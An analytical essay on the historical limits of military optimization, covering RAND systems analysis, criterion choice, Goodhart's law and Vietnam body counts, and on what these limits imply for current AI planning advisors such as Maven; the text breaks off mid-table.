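# Limits of optimization in adversarial strategy and what they imply for AI advisors

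## Systems analysis, AI advisors and what counts as a hard limit

Military optimization is the use of mathematics to find the best plan for a battle, a campaign or a whole force. An analyst writes down the possible plans, picks a measure of success and looks for the plan that scores highest on it. Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, found examples as far back as Thucydides, but the practice became widespread only in the Second World War, when Britain and the United States put scientists to work on the problems of their fleets and air forces. After the war it grew to cover which weapons to build and which wars to prepare for. It had successes but also serious failures, including the statistics by which American officials judged progress in Vietnam.

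The American armed forces now use software every day to draft plans for commanders. This gives some practical importance to the old question of whether those failures came from the analysts and their tools or from something about war that no analyst could have got around. Better software should do better if the analysts and their tools were at fault, but otherwise it is much less clear how it would help.

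### Optimization and its parts

Optimization means searching a set of options for the one that scores highest on a stated measure, within stated constraints. Charles Hitch was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He split any such analysis into five parts: an objective, the alternative ways of reaching it, the cost of each, a model (the equations that connect these), and a criterion (the rule that ranks the options).

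An example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. An air staff's objective is to land 120 bombs on a factory. Its options are to attack from high, middle or low altitude. Low-flying bombers hit the target more often, but the enemy also shoots more of them down. The staff's model consists of two estimates for each altitude, based on past raids: hits per bomber (h) and the share of bombers lost (r). The criterion is to lose as few bombers as possible.

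| Altitude | Hits per bomber (h) | Share lost (r) | Bombers needed (120/h) | Bombers lost (120r/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.0 | 4% | 120 | 4.8 |
| Middle | 1.2 | 6% | 100 | 6.0 |
| Low | 1.5 | 8% | 80 | 6.4 |

High altitude is best, with 4.8 expected losses. If the staff has only 100 bombers, that constraint rules out the high attack, and middle altitude becomes the best plan. If the commander instead wants to use as few bombers as possible, to save some for a second target the same night, the criterion has changed and low altitude is best. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases. There is also some reason to doubt the model, because the 4 per cent loss rate reflects how well the enemy's gunners shot at high-flying bombers last month, and the enemy can move the guns.

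### Operations research and systems analysis

*Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) lists bombing altitude among typical problems from the Second World War, along with the number of ships in a convoy, the spacing between them, the ratio of escorts to cargo ships and the best way to operate a radar. Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann, who also worked at RAND, called this kind of work operations research, the quantitative study of how best to use existing forces and equipment for a known, near-term goal. The analyst knows what equipment there is and what the commander wants, and has a fairly good idea of what the enemy has.

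Under those conditions the analysts often suggested changes that were demonstrably better than existing practice. Kahn and Mann attribute this to how new the equipment was. At Trafalgar, Nelson's flagship was forty years old, and an admiral who had spent a lifetime with such ships had little to learn from a mathematician. In the 1940s much of the equipment was so new that nobody had even a year's experience with it. With so little experience to draw on, "almost any honest, technically-competent person" could produce something useful.

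Systems analysis studies which forces, weapons and aims to choose years ahead, comparing cost and effect under uncertainty. It is broader than operations research, and Kahn and Mann likened the relation between the two to that between strategy and tactics. The systems analyst designs a force for situations five to ten years away, sometimes fifteen, and must also decide under what conditions the country will use that force and what it will want from it. Kahn and Mann wrote that in this work "competent, honest people often don't do very well."

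Hitch quantified the difference. When wartime analysts looked for the best bomber formation for raids deep into Germany, they could not change the type or number of aircraft, the bombs, the targets or the German defences. That left two, four or at most sixteen cases to compare. For a bomber that does not exist yet, all of those things vary. Ten variables with two possible values each give 2¹⁰ cases, a little over a thousand. With four values each, they give 4¹⁰, more than a million.

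An analyst could avoid the million cases by planning on a best guess about each factor. Hitch replied with an example in which there are ten uncertain factors and a 60 per cent chance of guessing each one correctly. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. So an analyst who relies on best guesses alone is almost certainly planning for a future that won't happen.

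There is no sharp line between the two activities, as Hitch recognized. *Military Systems Analysis* (Quade, 1963) gives examples of systems analysis ranging from choosing the next air-defence missile, which is about as simple as systems analysis gets, to designing an air defence for the entire United States.

According to Hounshell (1997), *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, RAND's researchers at first wanted a complete "science of warfare". Their first large study compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs for an attack on the Soviet Union, and it was a debacle. A second broad study, on air defence, also failed. RAND then turned to narrower questions, such as where to base bombers, and these studies established its reputation. In 1961 Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense and hired Hitch to run the Pentagon's budget. Systems analysis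 then became an ordinary part of how the department chose its forces.

### What AI advisors do now

An AI advisor produces, ranks or criticizes plans, but a person makes the decision. The American military has several, and the most established is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built. It grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in surveillance video so that analysts would not have to watch screens for sixteen hours a day. It now also shows intelligence reports, troop records and supply data in a single display.

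DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration of the system in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office. A user clicks on something in an image, which turns it into a "detection" that enters a workflow. The system then moves on to proposed courses of action, the military's term for candidate plans put before a commander. Officials work with the software to find the best aircraft or weapon for the target, choose a course of action and act on it, all in one program.

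Maven has moved from experiment to wide use across the US military. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every combatant command already used it. At a conference covered in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), a Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorized personnel their own accounts, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

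In a memo of March 9, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. That status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, as DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) explains. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's scheme for connecting all its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.)

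In Stanley's demonstration of Maven, a person starts the process by clicking on something. Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, instead runs software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the military's Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project.

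The War Department also uses general language models, the kind the public uses as chatbots. More than 1.3 million people had used its unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, within five months of its launch, according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there in August. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the department's version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

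The department has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found it unclear what the military would use these tools for. At least one use is Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, and that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

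According to the department's announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders stay in charge of each choice. In Maven, people switch data sources on and off, pick one of the proposed courses of action and approve the strike. The announcement does not explain how the agents rank the options or which ones they drop, which corresponds to the criterion in the bomber example. Whoever sets that criterion makes a good part of the decision before a commander picks from the short list.

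The share of targeting decisions left to people could also change without an announcement. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that having Maven propose targets for human review is fundamentally different from having the military do its targeting directly from the platform. Program-of-record status could, in theory, allow the second use. Knowing who is responsible would help, but *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November the Pentagon would not confirm who directs the Maven program. According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network program said that governing all the agents now spreading through the department would be nearly impossible.

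### Hard limits, practical limits and mistakes

A calculated plan can go wrong for three different reasons, and only one of them is very informative about future AI.

The analysts may have made a mistake that competent people with the same data and tools could have avoided. Hitch gives an example from American air defence. Standard doctrine gave certain interceptors enough armament for a 50 per cent chance of destroying a bomber, which seemed excellent by the standards of the last war. But getting an interceptor into position cost so much that the price of its armament hardly mattered, and more armament would have raised the chance of a kill by nearly half while reducing aircraft performance by only about 5 per cent. Hitch was sure that some officers had worked this out without even a rough written calculation.

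Or they may have hit a practical limit, one that shrinks as tools improve. Hitch remarked in 1955 that no machine could yet give a good chess player a match, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. A laptop can now handle the million cases that worried Hitch. Some practical limits are not technical. One official told Vincent in September 2026 that they got as much done in twenty minutes with a commercial AI model at home as in four hours on government systems, because the government version could not connect to other software or read an inbox.

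A hard limit is one that more data, computing power or intelligence would not remove. People tend to call limits hard too early. Defense One cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argued in July 2025 that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token (roughly, each piece of a word) it handles. He concluded that a model can't reliably do a task that needs more computation than its tokens allow. This may well be a hard limit for a fixed number of tokens, but a model can use more tokens by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or hand the calculation to an ordinary program. For most planning tasks, this makes the limit a practical one that is shrinking.

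The enemy's future behaviour is a better candidate for a hard limit. Hitch wrote in 1955 that the enemy "probably doesn't know himself" how he would act in 1960. If so, spies couldn't find out, because the decision hadn't been made. But people often predict each other's choices quite well without reading any documents, so this needs more argument before it counts as a hard limit. Prediction gets much harder if the enemy can guess what the planner expects and has a reason to do something else.

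Even if there is a hard limit on what anyone can know about a war, an AI advisor could still plan much better than a human staff. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, but a gambler who knows the odds will still take money from one who doesn't.

### The argument from past failures to AI

The case for expecting AI advisors to repeat the old disappointments has four steps:

1. Optimized plans failed for reasons that we can identify.
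2. Those reasons lie in the problem, and not in the analysts.
3. AI advisors face the same problem.
4. So AI advisors will meet the same limits.

The first step is a historical claim that can be checked case by case. The third is partly true today. Much of what Maven does resembles operations research, with known aircraft, known weapons and a target on a map, and those are the conditions in which Kahn and Mann thought almost anyone competent could help. Stanley drew a similar line in September 2026, saying that the Pentagon is "really good" at the tactical uses but not at working out what its supply chains should do today to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days (quoted in Harper). Even 180 days is far shorter than fifteen years. But Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), and the more of this work it takes on, the closer it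 comes to the kind that went badly before.

The second step is the contested one. Hitch gave an early version of it, under the heading "The difficulties are in the problems", to defend systems analysis. He argued that a general relying on intuition would face the same uncertain future and the same unpredictable enemy, so these difficulties were no reason to dismiss the analysts. As an analyst, Hitch had an interest in believing this. One difficulty he listed, having too many variables to compute, was largely a practical limit, and much of it has gone. But he also listed the lack of any clear statement of what the nation wants, which a faster computer can't supply.

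Within the same few years, RAND failed at broad questions and succeeded at narrow ones, which suggests that the problem mattered more than the people. But its failed bombing study also did not account for how little material the United States had for making atomic bombs. Better-informed analysts would have included this constraint, so its omission doesn't reflect a hard limit.

Those who expect AI to break the pattern can also dispute the second step. Perhaps enemy adaptation has defeated plans only because planners were slow. An unnamed official told Vincent in August that the department meant to field new capabilities "faster than our adversaries can adapt". A staff that can replan in minutes might stay ahead of an enemy who needs a week. Adaptation would then be a practical limit rather than a hard one, at least until the enemy gets similar software.

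## Choosing what a military plan should maximize

Some problems with optimized plans would remain even if the enemy never adapted. In the factory raid, the best altitude changed with the commander's aim, even though the estimates stayed the same. Software could find the right plan for either aim, but someone would first have to choose the aim.

Economists at RAND called the choice of what to maximize the criterion problem. People have to choose an optimizer's measure of success, and if they pick a poor one, a correct calculation can lead to the wrong recommendation. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) compared using the wrong criterion to answering the wrong question. He complained that analysts usually took the first plausible measure that came to mind.

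### The Paxson study

RAND ran into the problem in its failed study of an atomic attack on Soviet industry. Edwin Paxson, the mathematician who led the study, tried to put every part of the attack into equations. By 1949 the work was still far from finished, and RAND's president pressed for something the Air Force could use. Paxson then set a narrower task, which Watts (2017) quotes in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*. The aim was to choose the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in a single opening strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in an atomic bomb) and a fixed sum of money to buy a bomber force and run it for four years.

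The team finished in March 1950. It ranked the aircraft by three criteria, and each time the winner was a turboprop, a plane with propellers driven by a turbine engine.

| Criterion | Best aircraft |
|---|---|
| Most damage for a fixed cost | Turboprop of about 107,000 pounds |
| Most damage per pound of aircraft lost | Turboprop of about 107,000 pounds |
| Most damage per crew lost | Turboprop of about 170,000 pounds |

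Simple arithmetic explains why the last aircraft is heavier than the one above it. Each plane carries one crew, so:

damage per crew lost = damage per pound lost × pounds per plane

Counting crews instead of pounds multiplies each plane's score by its weight. The choice to count crews therefore guaranteed, before anyone ran the numbers, that the winner would either stay the same or be replaced by a heavier plane.

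*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) describes how the recommended attack would have overwhelmed Soviet defences with large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys carrying no bomb. Many crews would have died, but the bombs would have reached their targets. The main calculation gave the crews' lives zero weight because RAND's analysts did not see how to put a number on them. The analysts did count crews in the third ranking, but they could not say how much money or damage a crew was worth, so they couldn't combine that ranking with the other two.

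The criteria also left out anything that happened after the first strike. A bomber that came home could fly again, but unless the criterion counted losses, it was worth no more in Paxson's calculation than one that had crashed after dropping its bomb. The team considered neither a limited strike meant to persuade Moscow to halt an invasion of Europe nor an attack on Soviet nuclear forces instead of industry.

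Most Air Force officers were pilots, and they hated the study, according to a history that Hounshell quotes. They had hoped for a bomber far better than anything flying. In June 1950, General George Kenney of the Air University complained to the Air Force chief of staff about RAND's "budget" bombers and had his staff write a detailed critique. The staff argued that jets would be more efficient than turboprops if the Air Force had more money, and probably if the bombers flew more than one mission. Later that month, North Korea invaded the South. President Truman had proposed to hold defence spending to $14.3 billion for fiscal year 1950, and the figure for 1951 was more than $47 billion. The Air Force, which had already ordered its first jet bombers in 1948, rejected RAND's advice.

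Some of these problems came from factual errors rather than from the criteria. The team's model of air combat gave a Soviet interceptor a 60 per cent chance of shooting down a bomber from a position where the real figure in the Second World War was 2 per cent. The team also assumed that the United States would have no hydrogen bombs even by 1960, but the United States tested one in 1952. Better-informed analysts could have avoided at least the first error. Hounshell's charge that the team ignored the shortage of fissile material is harder to accept, because Paxson's statement of the problem fixed the supply in advance.

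Watts thinks the long career of the B-52 jet bomber, which entered service in 1955 and was still flying in 2017, largely vindicates the officers. This is fairly weak evidence, because nobody chose the B-52 with 2017 in mind, and pilots who liked fast jets would have wanted it anyway. The Air University's critique is more convincing, because the university points out that the criteria left out the second mission and gives a reason to think that including it would change the answer.

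### What RAND's economists concluded

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, wrote an internal critique almost at once. Banzhaf recounts that Hirshleifer objected to treating the supply of fissile material as fixed. That assumption made sense for a war next year, but a country planning years ahead can pay to make more. Paxson's team had plenty of money but few bombs to spend it on, which helps explain the many decoys.

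In January 1951 Hirshleifer, Hitch and four colleagues argued more generally that choosing the plan with the highest ratio of one physical output to one physical input will normally waste resources. *What Is the Best System?*, their paper, which Watts quotes at length, gives two reasons. The first is that doubling the number of bombers rarely doubles the damage, so the force with the best ratio is often too small. The second is that every plan uses several scarce resources at once. A planner who maximizes damage per pound of aircraft lost ignores how many crews and how much money the plan uses up.

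Roland McKean, another RAND economist, later gave the example of two bombing systems. One destroys 10 targets and costs $1 billion, and the other destroys 200 targets and costs $50 billion. The first destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the second only 4, but McKean pointed out that the first "might merely invite and lose a war inexpensively."

The economists' ideal was to maximize value minus cost rather than the ratio of value to cost. Suppose that destroying one target is worth *v* billion dollars to the country. The net value, in billions of dollars, is then 10*v* − 1 for the small system and 200*v* − 50 for the large one. The large system is better if 190*v* is more than 49, or if a target is worth more than about $258 million. Planners who used the ratio could choose between the systems without estimating what a target was worth.

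Hitch and McKean wrote in 1960 that there was no generally accepted way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from targets destroyed. The economists therefore recommended sub-optimization, which means solving a smaller problem with a measure that at least fits the larger aim, and they said that choosing the measure took judgment. Some of them doubted that the Air Force was benefiting much from systems analysis. Alchian and Kessel (1954), in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, warned that such analyses could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless they were used under different conditions.

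### How close Germany came in the Atlantic

The same problem comes up when people judge how a war is going. In the Battle of the Atlantic, German submarines (U-boats) tried to cut Britain off by sinking the merchant ships that supplied it. The most common measure of their success was the gross tonnage they sank, which measures the space inside ships, not their weight.

By that measure Germany was doing very well in 1942. The Allies lost 4.7 million gross tons of shipping to all causes in 1941 and 8.3 million in 1942. In November 1942 alone U-boats sank nearly 730,000 tons, and Germany lost only 13 of them. The British physicist Patrick Blackett, who worked on antisubmarine operations research, wrote after the war that at that point the Allies feared they would have too few ships to invade Europe in 1943 or even 1944.

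American, British and Canadian yards built about 7.1 million tons of ships in 1942, a million more than the U-boats sank, and Watts takes this as a sign that the Allies were keeping up. But total losses, including ships lost to aircraft, mines and accidents, were 8.3 million tons, over a million more than the yards built. The two totals come from different sources, so the exact gap is uncertain, but whether the fleet appeared to be growing depended on which losses were counted.

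In early 1943 the Allies were clearly building ships faster than they lost them. From January to April they lost 1.5 million tons of shipping, while American yards alone built 3.5 million. Even so, the measures gave sharply different results for March, when U-boats inflicted heavy losses on several convoys within three weeks.

| Measure | February 1943 | March 1943 | What March suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
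| Allied shipping lost, all theatres (tons) | 359,000 | 627,000 | Germany is gaining |
| New American ships minus Allied losses (tons) | +433,000 | +378,000 | The Allied fleet is growing |
| Share of North Atlantic convoy ships sunk | 3.8% | 8.4% | Most ships arrive, at twice the risk |
| Merchant ships sunk per U-boat lost, North Atlantic | 1.4 | 5.3 | Germany can afford to continue |

By May, the number of merchant ships sunk in the North Atlantic for each U-boat lost had dropped to 0.54, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspended the campaign there.

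The historian Clay Blair concluded in the 1990s that the U-boats never came close to cutting the supply line, and the historian Andrew Roberts wrote that Britain's survival was never really in doubt. Watts sides with them against Blackett, but they were partly answering a different question. Blackett worried about having enough ships to invade Europe, while Blair and Roberts were asking whether Britain could hold out. A fleet can be large enough to feed Britain and still too small to carry an army across the Channel and supply it, so all three may have been right.

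The choice of measure would have changed a planner's orders. The British Admiralty's first line of defence was to steer convoys around the U-boats. This sinks no U-boats, so an optimizer told to sink as many as possible would assign it no value and might send the escorts off to hunt instead. An optimizer told to lose as few merchant ships as possible could keep them all in port. The Allies wanted cargo to keep arriving without losing more ships and sailors than they could bear, and no single wartime statistic measured that.

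### Whether a general method exists

Hitch and McKean wrote in 1960 that there is no all-purpose criterion, because the right one depends on what options the decision-maker has, what they must take as given and what they can measure. James Schlesinger, a RAND analyst who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote in 1967 that measures for the larger problems might improve but would always contain a substantial subjective element. Watts goes further and tries to establish beyond reasonable doubt, by going through cases, that the problem of choosing the right criterion has no universal solution.

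The Allied bombing of Germany is another case. American economists who surveyed the results judged the bombing by German arms production, and they were unimpressed because production kept rising until mid-1944. But 2,262 German fighter pilots died in the five months before the Normandy landings, from a force that averaged 2,283 pilots at any one time. If the aim was to clear German fighters from the sky for the invasion, the bombers and their escorts did very well.

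Watts admits that his claim may not be provable and that he did not choose his cases at random. He argues that he only needs some cases with very different criteria. That is enough to show that no single criterion fits every case, but not that there is no general method for finding the right one each time. A doctor's general rules for prescribing, for example, lead to different drugs for different patients. Watts would have to rule out every procedure that takes the facts of a case and produces a suitable criterion, and no list of cases can do that. Nobody has found such a procedure since 1951, which is some evidence that none exists, but people have also failed for a long time at many things that turned out to be possible.

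Two generals could agree on every fact, including how many crews each plan will lose and how many targets it will destroy, and still disagree about how many targets a crew is worth. More data about bombers can't settle this, since they already agree on the data. So any optimizer needs some information about what people want, which looks like a hard limit on optimization.

This limit is narrower than it may seem, though. Almost everyone who wants factories ruined or ships sunk wants this in order to win or prevent a war, and whether ruined factories help to win a war is a factual question that better analysis can help to answer. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, argued that there is no essential difference between means and ends, and that analysts can help to choose high-level aims as well as low-level ones. RAND's analysts sometimes did this, as in Albert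 Wohlstetter's study of air bases, where the main criterion emerged only during the work.

But higher aims are harder to use in calculations. James Lipp's group at RAND began its 1948 report on air defence from the assumption that American policy must above all prevent a major war. Watts admires the report, which was probably closer to what the country wanted than anything in Paxson's study, but it didn't recommend any particular defence system.

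Hitch's point about intuition applies here too, because a general who decides by instinct still ranks the options by some unwritten criterion. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, eds., 1968) includes a chapter that lists approximate measures among the unavoidable limits of analysis, but Quade and Boucher still thought analysis gave better results than any alternative.

### Learning the criterion from people

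If the missing information is in people's heads, an AI advisor could ask for it. It could put choices to a commander and work out from the answers what the commander cares about. It could also compute the best plan under each of many criteria and show where those plans differ. This is probably the best reply to the criterion problem, and the factory raid shows how well it can work.

Attacking from low altitude instead of high frees 40 bombers for other work but adds 1.6 losses, or one extra loss for every 25 bombers freed. This replaces a vague question about aims with a specific one, whether freeing 25 bombers is worth one extra loss. A commander who thinks it is should attack low, and one who doesn't should attack high. The middle altitude is never the best choice, because moving from high to middle frees only 17 bombers per extra loss, while moving from middle to low frees 50, so anyone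 who would accept the first trade should also accept the second. This assumes that there are enough bombers for all three plans and that the commander would accept the same rate of exchange throughout.

An AI advisor could also revise its answer quickly. When the defence budget more than tripled in 1950, Paxson's study was already out of date. Software could rerun all the study's 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs under the new budget the same day.

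Hitch had already considered a version of this idea in 1953. He wrote that analysts who thought of several criteria would try them all and let a commander compromise among the results, which he considered much too casual. The Paxson study shows why. Its three criteria led to different aircraft weights, but all led to a turboprop. Because all three assumed a single strike, this agreement could not show whether a turboprop was best for a longer war, though it might have looked like strong confirmation. An AI advisor could draw up a much longer list of criteria, and a good advisor today would very likely think of the second mission, as the Air University's staff did, but the list could still leave out something that nobody had thought to mention.

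It is also unclear whose aims an AI advisor should learn. In 1950 the pilots wanted jets, while a board of senior officers had some sympathy for RAND's cheaper force. An advisor that learned from the pilots' choices would have recommended jets whether or not they were good for the country. It could usefully report that the two groups disagreed, but someone would still have to decide between them.

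In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, describes using language models for campaign planning there. His team worked mostly in Maven, which at the time provided Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The command has to keep its forces ready, manage the alliance with Japan and carry out policy, often all at once and under different authorities. The planners asked the models to define the command's roles and missions. Each draft was tidy and defensible, and made sense of the command by ranking one of its roles below another.

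Denzel worries that drafts like these can hide the fact that nobody has decided what to prioritize. The models tended to produce evenly weighted objectives and balanced lists of tasks, and a plan that treats everything as important gives a commander no basis for choosing what to give up when resources run short. He has seen staffs act as if a coherent AI recommendation could replace a decision. He thinks better data or prompts can't fix this, because "Priority is not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority."

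Denzel's account also supports the optimists. New drafts took almost no effort, so the planners could produce several, see where each one failed, and learn where the commander's judgment was needed. They eventually recommended that the commander stop looking for a single mission and accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. Denzel wants staffs to present AI drafts with an analysis of where they fail, which is close to what the optimists propose.

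This is one planner's account, with no comparison group and no way to tell whether the plan was any good. Denzel acknowledges that human staffs also wrote balanced plans that avoided hard choices, though it took them longer. The tendency to smooth over conflicts could well be a practical limit rather than a fundamental one, since a staff can ask a model to list what each draft sacrifices, and later models may do this without being asked. The commander would still have to decide whether to accept the sacrifice, and a polished draft makes it easier to approve a plan without noticing that it sacrifices anything.

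## Measures that stop working when they become targets

Paxson's criteria were poor from the start because they left out everything after the first strike. A good measure can also become a poor one. Suppose a headquarters notices that districts with many night patrols lose few villages to guerrillas, so the number of patrols is a sensible guide to which districts are doing well. If the headquarters then starts promoting officers for night patrols, some will send their men to sit outside the gate until morning and report it as a patrol. The number of reported patrols will rise, but headquarters will no longer learn much from it about the villages.

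More care at the start might have eased Paxson's criterion problem, but it would not have helped this headquarters, because its measure worked until people acted on it.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people act to raise it. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart made the more general point, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control. The law matters most for proxy metrics, which people measure in place of a goal they can't measure. Armies, for example, can't directly measure how close an enemy is to giving up, so they count other things.

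### Four ways for a proxy to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. The table adds an invented military example of each.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus some error, so a top score is partly luck | The gun crew with last month's best score probably also had the best weather |
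| Extremal | The link holds over the usual range and breaks outside it | Bigger convoys lose a smaller share of their ships, until one is too big for any port to unload |
| Causal | Proxy and goal go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Patrols in safe districts meet few attacks, but a commander can also get few attacks by cancelling the patrols |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims manipulates the proxy | An enemy who learns that headquarters counts captured rifles leaves old ones behind |

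*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, since a planner who knows how noisy a score is can discount the score accordingly. The same problem comes up again with selection among noisy estimates. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because a system's behaviour changes sharply once someone pushes it beyond familiar conditions.

The harm the error does also depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a very simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the law is very weak, and a planner who picks high values of M mostly gets high values of G too, though not as high as M. But if the error follows a power law, under which extreme values are much more common, and has a thicker tail than the goal, then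 among the top values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G. For example, a battalion that reports ten times as many kills as any other is more likely to have made up its figures than to have fought ten times as well.

### The crossover point

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in South Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, fought a war of attrition because there was no front line to push forward. American units searched for Viet Cong guerrillas and North Vietnamese regulars and tried to kill them faster than the enemy could replace them. Once losses passed the "crossover point", where they exceeded the most soldiers the enemy could replace, its force would shrink. Westmoreland expected that Hanoi would eventually have to negotiate or stop fighting.

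This strategy made the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after a fight, one of the most important numbers in the war. *R* depended on recruiting in villages that the Americans could barely observe and on traffic down jungle trails. American units could try to raise *L* and report it every week.

Tracking the body count made some sense. According to a partial defence of the measure in War on the Rocks, much of the American effort went into fighting well-equipped, centrally organized units. Few of those soldiers were part-time insurgents who might change sides, so it mattered how many of them were left.

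On April 27, 1967, Westmoreland told President Johnson that the enemy had 285,000 men in South Vietnam, and that the Americans appeared to have reached the crossover point in March, except in the two northern provinces. Johnson asked whether the enemy couldn't add divisions too, and if so, "where does it all end?" The *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records the conversation.

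Three days earlier Robert Komer, a White House adviser, had sent Johnson a memo that flatly questioned the official estimates of enemy strength. Komer believed that the United States was already winning in the South, but he had particular doubts about both sides of the comparison, Viet Cong recruiting (*R*) and losses (*L*) there.

### Why the counts grew

Officers had personal reasons to report high numbers. In the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), a colonel tells a general that the Viet Cong are getting harder to find. The general replies that brigade commanders aren't hard to find. Colonels commanded brigades, so the general was threatening to replace him.

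Junior officers felt the same pressure. Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy* describes a 1970 study of military professionalism in which they said superiors gave them quotas and sent them back to recount until they had enough bodies. Young combat officers usually said that nobody in the field believed the count.

According to *The War in Numbers*, the Army's weekly, monthly and yearly figures for Americans killed in combat were quite accurate. Each American death produced a report about a named person, and a higher total helped nobody's career. Enemy deaths were harder to verify. The bodies lay in jungle that a unit might leave within the hour, and often the only people who could check the count were those who looked better when it was high.

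The best-known evidence on inflation comes from Douglas Kinnard, the retired general in the obituary, who was chief of operations analysis at Westmoreland's headquarters in 1966 and 1967. In 1974 Kinnard, by then a political scientist, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. About 111 generals, or 64 per cent, completed it, according to a 2026 review of Kinnard's book *The War Managers* by Frank Jones of the US Army War College. Kinnard promised them anonymity and interviewed some afterwards.

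Sixty-one per cent of those who answered said body counts were "often inflated". One respondent called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army." Fifty-five per cent thought the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each allied death, was a misleading way to estimate progress.

These are opinions from several years later, and over a third of the generals didn't reply. The survey also doesn't measure how much the counts were inflated. Kinnard later told the *Washington Post* that 61 per cent had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the wording Jones gives. Still, generals had little to gain by saying that their own commands had reported false numbers, so their answers are fairly strong evidence that the practice was common.

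Not every commander pursued a high body count. HistoryNet quotes Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, as saying that he didn't know his division's count and didn't much care.

An inflated measure can still be useful. An analyst who knows that every count is double the true number can divide by two, and the trend will be right even without that correction. The Pentagon Papers describe officials reasoning this way at the end of 1966. They accepted that the military had always overstated enemy losses, but the bias seemed reasonably consistent, so a sharp rise in reported losses looked like real progress. The kill ratio had also risen from 3.3 to 4.2 in six months.

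This is a good argument as long as the pressure to report high numbers stays the same. If commanders press harder, the bias grows and the reported numbers rise with it. The reports alone couldn't show whether units were killing more people or exaggerating more.

### Who started the fights

The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office found that the enemy started most of the fights and could therefore control its own losses. This problem would have remained even if every count had been honest. Alain Enthoven, who headed the office, and Smith report the finding in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), which gives the office's side of the story. The original studies are in the Pentagon Papers and in Thayer (1975), *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*, a collection of the office's monthly reports.

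The analysts took detailed accounts of 56 fights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon (a few dozen soldiers), and sorted them by how they began.

| How the fight began | Fights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacked American troops as they landed | 7 | 12.5% |
| Enemy attacked an American defensive position | 17 | 30% |
| Enemy ambushed or encircled a moving American unit | 13 | 23% |
| Americans were surprised by an enemy who had dug in | 7 | 12.5% |
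| Americans attacked a dug-in enemy they knew about | 3 | 5% |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 | 9% |
| Both sides met by chance | 4 | 7% |

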